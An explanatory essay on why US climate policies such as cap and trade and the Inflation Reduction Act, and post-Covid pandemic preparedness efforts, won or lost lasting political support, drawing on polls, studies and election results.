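Barack Obama and John McCain, the main candidates for president in 2008, both supported cap and trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. Its target was to cut emissions 17% below 2005 levels by 2020, and it gave away most of the early permits to protect consumers and industry.

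Opponents called the climate bill "cap and tax". Democratic leaders could not find 60 votes in the Senate and gave up in July 2010. The Democrats lost 63 House seats that fall, mostly because of the weak economy and anger about Obama's health care law. Several Democrats who had voted against the bill also lost, because they came from conservative districts. Even so, members of Congress remembered taking a risky vote on a bill that never became law.

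In October 2010, Joe Manchin, a Democrat running for the Senate in West Virginia, fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a campaign ad. In 2022, he cast one of the 50 Senate votes Democrats needed to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, by far the largest American climate law. The law offered tax credits for clean power, electric cars, home improvements and factories. These credits and the law's other energy and climate spending were originally estimated to cost about $370 billion over ten years. The law set no limit on emissions and charged most companies nothing for them.

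The energy credits were meant to give the people who benefited from them a reason to defend them. By some counts, about 80% of the private investment announced after the law passed was in districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter supporting the credits.

That July, Congress ended or shortened many of them in the One Big Beautiful Bill. Buyers of electric cars lost their credit at the end of September 2025. To keep theirs, developers of wind and solar farms had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or have their projects running by the end of 2027. The bill passed the House by 218 to 214 with only two Republicans opposed, so at least 19 of the 21 who had signed the letter voted for it.

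Those members had reasons to vote for Trump's main bill. The savings helped pay for tax cuts they wanted, and opposing the bill could have led to a primary challenge. Many of the factories were still planned or under construction, so they had few workers who would notice a threat to their jobs. Voters with new jobs might not have connected them to a tax credit their employer claimed.

Congress did keep long-term tax credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, grid batteries and carbon capture, and extended one for biofuels. Oil companies, farmers and the nuclear industry had long-standing allies among Republicans, whereas Trump had campaigned against wind turbines and electric cars. The governing party's existing support for an industry seems to have protected its credits better than investment in congressional districts did.

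The way Democrats passed the law also made it easier to cut. They passed it without a single Republican vote, using the special procedure for budget bills to avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement. Republicans later used the same procedure to undo much of it.

### Why American opinion divided by party

In the late 1990s, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. Pew's surveys asked whether there was solid evidence that the earth was warming, and recorded a sharp change while Congress was debating cap and trade:

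| Saw solid evidence of warming | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| April 2008 | 83% | 75% | 49% |
| October 2009 | 75% | 53% | 35% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 24 points to 40 in less than three years. The gap on priorities was even wider. In early 2020, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told Pew that climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

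One explanation is that voters follow their parties' leaders. When McCain supported cap and trade in 2008, Republicans could worry about the climate without disagreeing with their party, but that changed when the party opposed Obama's bill almost unanimously. Britain offers some support for this view. British voters heard the same science and went through the same financial crisis, but no comparable divide opened while the leaders of both main parties supported climate policy.

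From April 2008 to October 2009, belief in warming fell by 22 points among independents, more than among either party's supporters. The recession can explain this drop, but the influence of party leaders can't, because independents had no leader to follow. People worried about their jobs may have become less willing to accept a problem that looked expensive to solve. However, the gap between the parties remained after the economy recovered.

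Others emphasize the fossil fuel companies and conservative groups that spent years spreading doubt about climate science, which could explain why Republican leaders changed their minds. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who supported a carbon tax, lost his primary badly in 2010, and other Republicans could have concluded that supporting one was politically risky. Inglis had broken with his party on other subjects too, so it is unclear how much the carbon tax contributed to his defeat.

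Some Republicans may object more to climate policies than to climate science. In a 2014 experiment, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave people the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, followed by different policies. Among Republicans, 55% agreed with the statement when the policy relied on the free market, but 22% did when it involved taxes or regulation. Democrats' answers hardly changed. The result suggests that the choice of policy can change what people say about a risk, but a short experiment can't show how much this effect contributed to a partisan divide that developed over decades.

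Part of the change may have come from moderates who stopped calling themselves Republicans, which would make the remaining Republicans more skeptical on average even if nobody changed their mind about the climate. Researchers can test this by interviewing the same people repeatedly, which most of these polls did not do.

### Which designs had defenders

Both consumer-facing carbon prices had costs that were easier to see than their benefits. Drivers saw the price of gasoline every week, while tax cuts and rebates arrived separately and were easy to forget.

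| Policy | Where people saw the cost | Who gained directly | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price | Electricity bills | Households, through tax cuts and benefits | Repealed after two years |
| Canada's fuel charge | Gas stations and heating bills | Households, through rebates | Set to zero after six years |
| Canada's industrial price | Large companies' accounts | Companies that beat the standard | Kept in 2025 |
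| Britain's Climate Change Act | Nowhere directly, though policies under it add to bills | Electricity companies, through those policies | In force, with a promise to repeal it |
| Ontario's wind policy | Near turbines | Developers and landowners | Frozen after three years |
| US Inflation Reduction Act | The federal budget | Manufacturers, developers and buyers | Heavily cut after three years |

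Hidden costs helped some policies, but the American subsidies show that this isn't enough. Researchers generally expect policies to last if they give large benefits to a particular group or steadily benefit more people, according to the work reviewed in *Self reinforcing and self undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation* (Hoffmann, 2020). Patashnik similarly argues that lasting reforms need organized supporters. Hoffmann points to an exception in Ontario, where payments to wind producers failed to build a strong coalition.

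British Columbia's carbon tax, one of Hoffmann's successes, has since failed. The province ended the consumer part in April 2025, on the day Ottawa stopped requiring provinces to have one. The tax had lasted through almost 17 years of political change, so even a long record does not prove that a policy is safe.

A policy's supporters protect it best when the party that wants to end it needs them. Britain's electricity companies influenced Conservative governments for years, but they could not stop the party from turning against climate policy when it was in opposition and losing voters to Reform. American clean energy companies had factories in Republican districts but less influence in the party than the oil industry.

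Australia's independent climate advisers outlasted its carbon price, and Britain's committee has helped keep the government's failures in public view. Both bodies survived partly because they had little power to impose costs. Giving them more power could make climate policy steadier, but it would also strengthen the complaint that nobody elected them.

Some changes outlast the policies that produced them. A Conservative government in Ontario canceled more than 700 renewable energy contracts in 2018 and repealed the Green Energy Act, but it did not bring back coal. The province had closed its last coal-fired power station in 2014 and would have had to pay to rebuild the industry.

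## Pandemic preparedness as an election issue after Covid-19

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet preventing the next pandemic never became a major issue in an American election. In 2022, a candidate for Congress who campaigned on it lost his primary by a wide margin, and the backers of a California ballot measure decided it was the wrong year to ask voters for money. That December, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in a bill that few voters heard about, but the next administration left the office without staff.

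### Votes for relief

The best-known explanation comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which matched federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties to the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief meant money paid after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1.

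The study compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county's lasting loyalty to one party could not explain the result. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on its vote.

Voters rewarded the president's party only for relief that went directly to individuals, not for money spent on public purposes such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra also tested whether voters failed to reward preparedness because projects often outlast the president who starts them. They found that projects that began and ended within one term won the party no more votes than longer ones.

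Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in disaster preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness spending prevented about $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Counting later years, and allowing for interest and depreciation, they put the benefit at about $15 for each dollar. That is an average, and an extra dollar would probably achieve less if the government had already funded the most urgent projects. The damage figures also exclude disease, so the $15 estimate does not apply to vaccines or virus monitoring.

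Even a catastrophe raised interest in preparedness only briefly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the drop, but the decline fits Downs's issue-attention cycle.

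### Do voters actually dislike prevention?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters want prevention and that researchers had misread them. Healy and Malhotra had inferred what people wanted from how they voted, while Gilens and colleagues asked 2,932 adults directly in a 2021 survey. Of those surveyed, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the opposite.

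Respondents then considered an imaginary governor running for reelection who either had or had not increased spending on prevention or relief. They learned that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programs. More spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as more spending on relief. It also raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

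Referendum results offer some support for the survey finding. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums since 1990 in which legislators asked voters to approve a measure solely about preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures that legislators put to voters over a similar period. When the researchers repeated their main survey questions in the fall of 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points, but people still strongly preferred prevention to relief, so the pandemic alone doesn't explain the survey result.

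Both studies could be right. People may want prevention without knowing which politicians have paid for it. In Healy and Malhotra's data, preparedness spending never reached $2 a person in the three years before an election, excluding a firefighting program that grew after September 11, 2001. Few voters could have noticed so little spending. Gilens and colleagues supplied the missing information. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, which would give legislators little reason to advertise prevention.

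But information may not be the whole problem, since Healy and Malhotra found no reward for larger projects either. The imaginary governor also had no opponent, and respondents knew almost nothing else about him or her. In a real election, voters also weigh a record on prevention against prices, abortion and party loyalty. The governor's relief spending was imaginary too, so respondents received no money from it, and direct payments were the only kind of disaster spending that won votes in the earlier study.

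Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for the Covid response and economic relief, including three rounds of payments to households. Trump had his name printed on the 2020 checks. In January 2021, Democrats won two Senate runoffs in Georgia after promising $2,000 checks, although many other things influenced those races. The preparedness plan that the White House published that September included no payments to households and would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, about 1.4% of what Congress provided for Covid.

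### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Carrick Flynn ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district. He had co-founded the AI policy research group GovAI and written about superintelligent AI, but he campaigned on pandemics. His campaign manager told Willamette Week that he was running to "ensure we never go through another pandemic like this again" (*Independent expenditures for congressional candidate Carrick Flynn approach 6 million*, 2022).

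Most of the money behind Flynn came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then the richest person in cryptocurrency. It spent $10.45 million supporting Flynn, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, and $936,000 attacking the front-runner, state representative Andrea Salinas. By late April, no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside spending as Flynn, OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district* (2022) reported.

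House Majority PAC, a group close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, added $939,000. Six of Flynn's rivals condemned the PAC's intervention in a joint statement quoted in OPB's *National Democrats choose favorite via PAC* (2022). Salinas also had outside help, including just over $1 million from BOLD PAC, according to ProPublica's *Oregon's 6th District House Race*.

Salinas beat Flynn 36.6% to 18.6% with about 92% of the vote counted, according to GameTimePA's *2022 Oregon U.S. House* (2022). Flynn came second of nine candidates. Willamette Week calculated in *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) that Flynn's campaign and its allies spent $1,217 for each vote he received, compared with $101 for Salinas.

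Flynn lost for plenty of local reasons. He had moved back to Oregon in 2020 and never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city. He also angered environmentalists by criticizing efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. Salinas had a legislative record and the support of the state's largest union, and promised to expand access to abortion, act on climate change and lower drug prices, according to OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022). She was already running an ad on abortion when the Supreme Court's draft decision overturning *Roe v. Wade* leaked two weeks before the primary.

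*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a supporter's post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, blamed Flynn's loss on his inexperience and weak local ties. It noted that he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. A local Democratic official replied that Salinas had shown she could deliver several things people in Oregon needed from a representative. The official counted fewer than ten donations to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas.

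Flynn had so many other disadvantages that his defeat is weak evidence of whether voters liked his main idea. It is better evidence that advertising could not make pandemic prevention decisive. None of the leading candidates opposed preventing pandemics, so the issue helped Flynn only with voters who thought he would be much better at it. Outside money also became an issue itself, as it did four years later when Alex Bores lost in Manhattan.

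The timing was also poor. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem, but by the fall of 2022 only a few percent did. That November, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, and pandemic prevention lost one of its largest political donors. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

### A California measure that never reached voters

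The California Pandemic Early Detection and Prevention Act would have added a 0.75% state tax on personal income over $5 million for ten years. Someone earning $7 million would have paid an extra $15,000 a year. Half of the revenue would have gone to a new California Institute for Pandemic Prevention, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Provide Funding for Pandemic Detection and Prevention* (2024).

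Backers of California's public health tax said they had collected the roughly one million signatures needed to put it on the November 2022 ballot. They then deliberately missed the deadline by a day, which moved the measure to 2024. *California's public health tax is dead for the year* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) quoted a political strategist who said voters were usually comfortable taxing the rich, but that inflation had made them very worried about the economy.

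Govern For California, which opposed the tax, says it helped cause the delay by persuading the backers to stay off the 2022 ballot, and that this left it free to fight Proposition 30, a different tax on high incomes. Proposition 30 would have paid for electric cars and wildfire prevention. About 58% of voters rejected it, so the backers of the pandemic measure had good reason to be nervous about their own tax.

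The initiative's proponents permanently withdrew it on June 27, 2024, before the state printed the ballots, according to *Report on Initiatives Removed Propositions* (Wilkinson and Cole, 2024). Govern For California had been negotiating with the proponents while forming a committee to campaign against the measure if it went ahead.

Californians might have approved the tax, since they had paid for prevention before. In November 2006, 14 months after Katrina, 64% of voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for levees and flood control. But a bond spreads its cost over many years and doesn't single out a group of taxpayers to pay more. The vote on the pandemic tax would also have come more than four years after Covid arrived.

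### The federal request

President Biden did not have to win a referendum, but he did need Congress to pay for preparedness.

| Date | Bill or proposal | Money for preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Biden's infrastructure plan | $30 billion over four years |
| September 2021 | White House preparedness plan | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, starting with $15 billion |
| November 2021 | Build Back Better bill, as passed by the House | About $10 billion, shared with other public health work |
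| March 2022 | Biden's budget request | $88.2 billion over five years |
| August 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | No preparedness program |
| December 2022 | Annual spending bill | None of the $88.2 billion program |

Preparedness first had to compete for money with child care, health insurance and climate programs, which Democratic leaders had put in the same bill. They then cut the bill's total by roughly half to win over Senator Joe Manchin. Families would have noticed the loss of a child care subsidy, and many groups lobbied for the other programs. Experts and some public health organizations supported preparedness, but no politician expected to lose an election for cutting it. Manchin rejected the whole bill that December.

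The cost of responding to Covid also made it harder to fund preparedness. In March 2022, the White House asked for $22.5 billion more for Covid vaccines, tests and treatments. Republicans wanted to know how the money already approved had been spent. House leaders cut the request to $15.6 billion, then dropped it when some Democrats objected to funding part of it with money taken back from their states. With Congress unwilling to pay for vaccines against a virus that was still killing Americans, $88.2 billion to prepare for a future one had little chance.

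### What passed quietly

Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, wrote the PREVENT Pandemics Act together, and the Senate health committee approved it 20 to 2 in March 2022. Congress passed it that December as part of a $1.7 trillion spending bill. It created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House and required Senate confirmation for directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

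Obscurity helped the act because it cost little and neither party had campaigned on it. But negotiators left out a proposed national inquiry into the pandemic, the part most likely to attract public attention. Culpepper's work suggests that organized interests do well when the public pays little attention. In this case, the main beneficiaries were officials and members of Congress who wanted the government to be better organized.

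The new office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general. In April 2024, Trump told Time that he would disband it. His first administration had folded a similar White House team into another one in 2018. The new office was established by law, so he could not abolish it alone, but in 2025 his administration left it largely unstaffed. Gerald Parker, the White House's senior biosecurity official, resigned that July.

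The Senate must still confirm the CDC director. The Senate health committee has voted to approve Erica Schwartz's nomination, according to CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward*. But confirmation does not protect a director from being fired. The White House fired Susan Monarez, the first director confirmed under this requirement, less than a month into the job.

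An older preparedness law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, has lapsed. Congress passed it in 2006, after September 11 and Katrina had exposed gaps in the federal response. The act brought earlier reforms together and created a position for a senior health official responsible for preparedness, according to *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), published by ASPR, the agency that grew out of that position.

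The law's core powers expired in 2023. A bipartisan spending deal in December 2024 included a renewal, but Republicans dropped the renewal after Elon Musk and Trump attacked the deal as a whole. On November 24, 2026, Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act on AI safety, introduced a new renewal bill with the Republican Neal Dunn. Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) says the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies and for the companies that supply drugs and vaccines. Dunn called for clear coordination among federal agencies, which was supposed to be the White House office's job. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

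Some preparedness programs continued after their authorization expired in 2023, because Congress can fund programs without a current authorization. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* still lists public health and preparedness among the purposes of the 2027 health spending bill. But programs that depend on annual funding are easier to cut. Federal health agencies have asked for much more money, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. In August 2025, the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology Trump's first administration had used to get Covid vaccines in under a year.

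### Did the party divide turn people against preparedness?

Covid led to binding laws, but many of them restricted public health officials. The Washington Post counted at least 30 states, nearly all with Republican legislatures, that had limited public health powers by 2023. In Ohio, legislators overrode Republican Governor Mike DeWine's veto to give themselves the power to cancel health orders. In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that limited a governor's emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

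There is a reasonable case for some of these laws. Governors had used emergency powers for more than a year to close businesses and schools, and legislators could fairly argue that elected representatives should vote on restrictions that last so long. But a legislature may take weeks to approve an order that is useful only in the first few days of an outbreak.

People can oppose health orders and still support preparedness. In the 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, majorities of Trump voters, Republicans and people with little trust in government said the government should have spent more to prepare before Covid arrived. Majorities of each group also prioritized pandemic prevention over relief. They were less supportive of preventing pandemics than of preventing disasters in general, but they were also less supportive of pandemic relief.

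Covid probably turned many Republicans against mandates and the officials who issued them more than against preparedness itself. But the two share agencies and budgets, so a voter may want the government to detect new viruses early without trusting the CDC to do it. Nicholas Short said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that voters are unlikely to punish spending on prevention if it is bipartisan and not wasteful. Covid made bipartisan support much harder to get.

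In 2021, Indiana's Republican legislature overrode the governor's veto of a bill requiring elected officials to approve local health orders stricter than the state's. Two years later, it raised funding for county health departments from about $7 million a year to $75 million in the first year and $150 million in the second. The funding, unlike the limits on health orders, depended on the budget, and legislators cut it to $40 million a year in 2025 after the state's revenue forecast fell.
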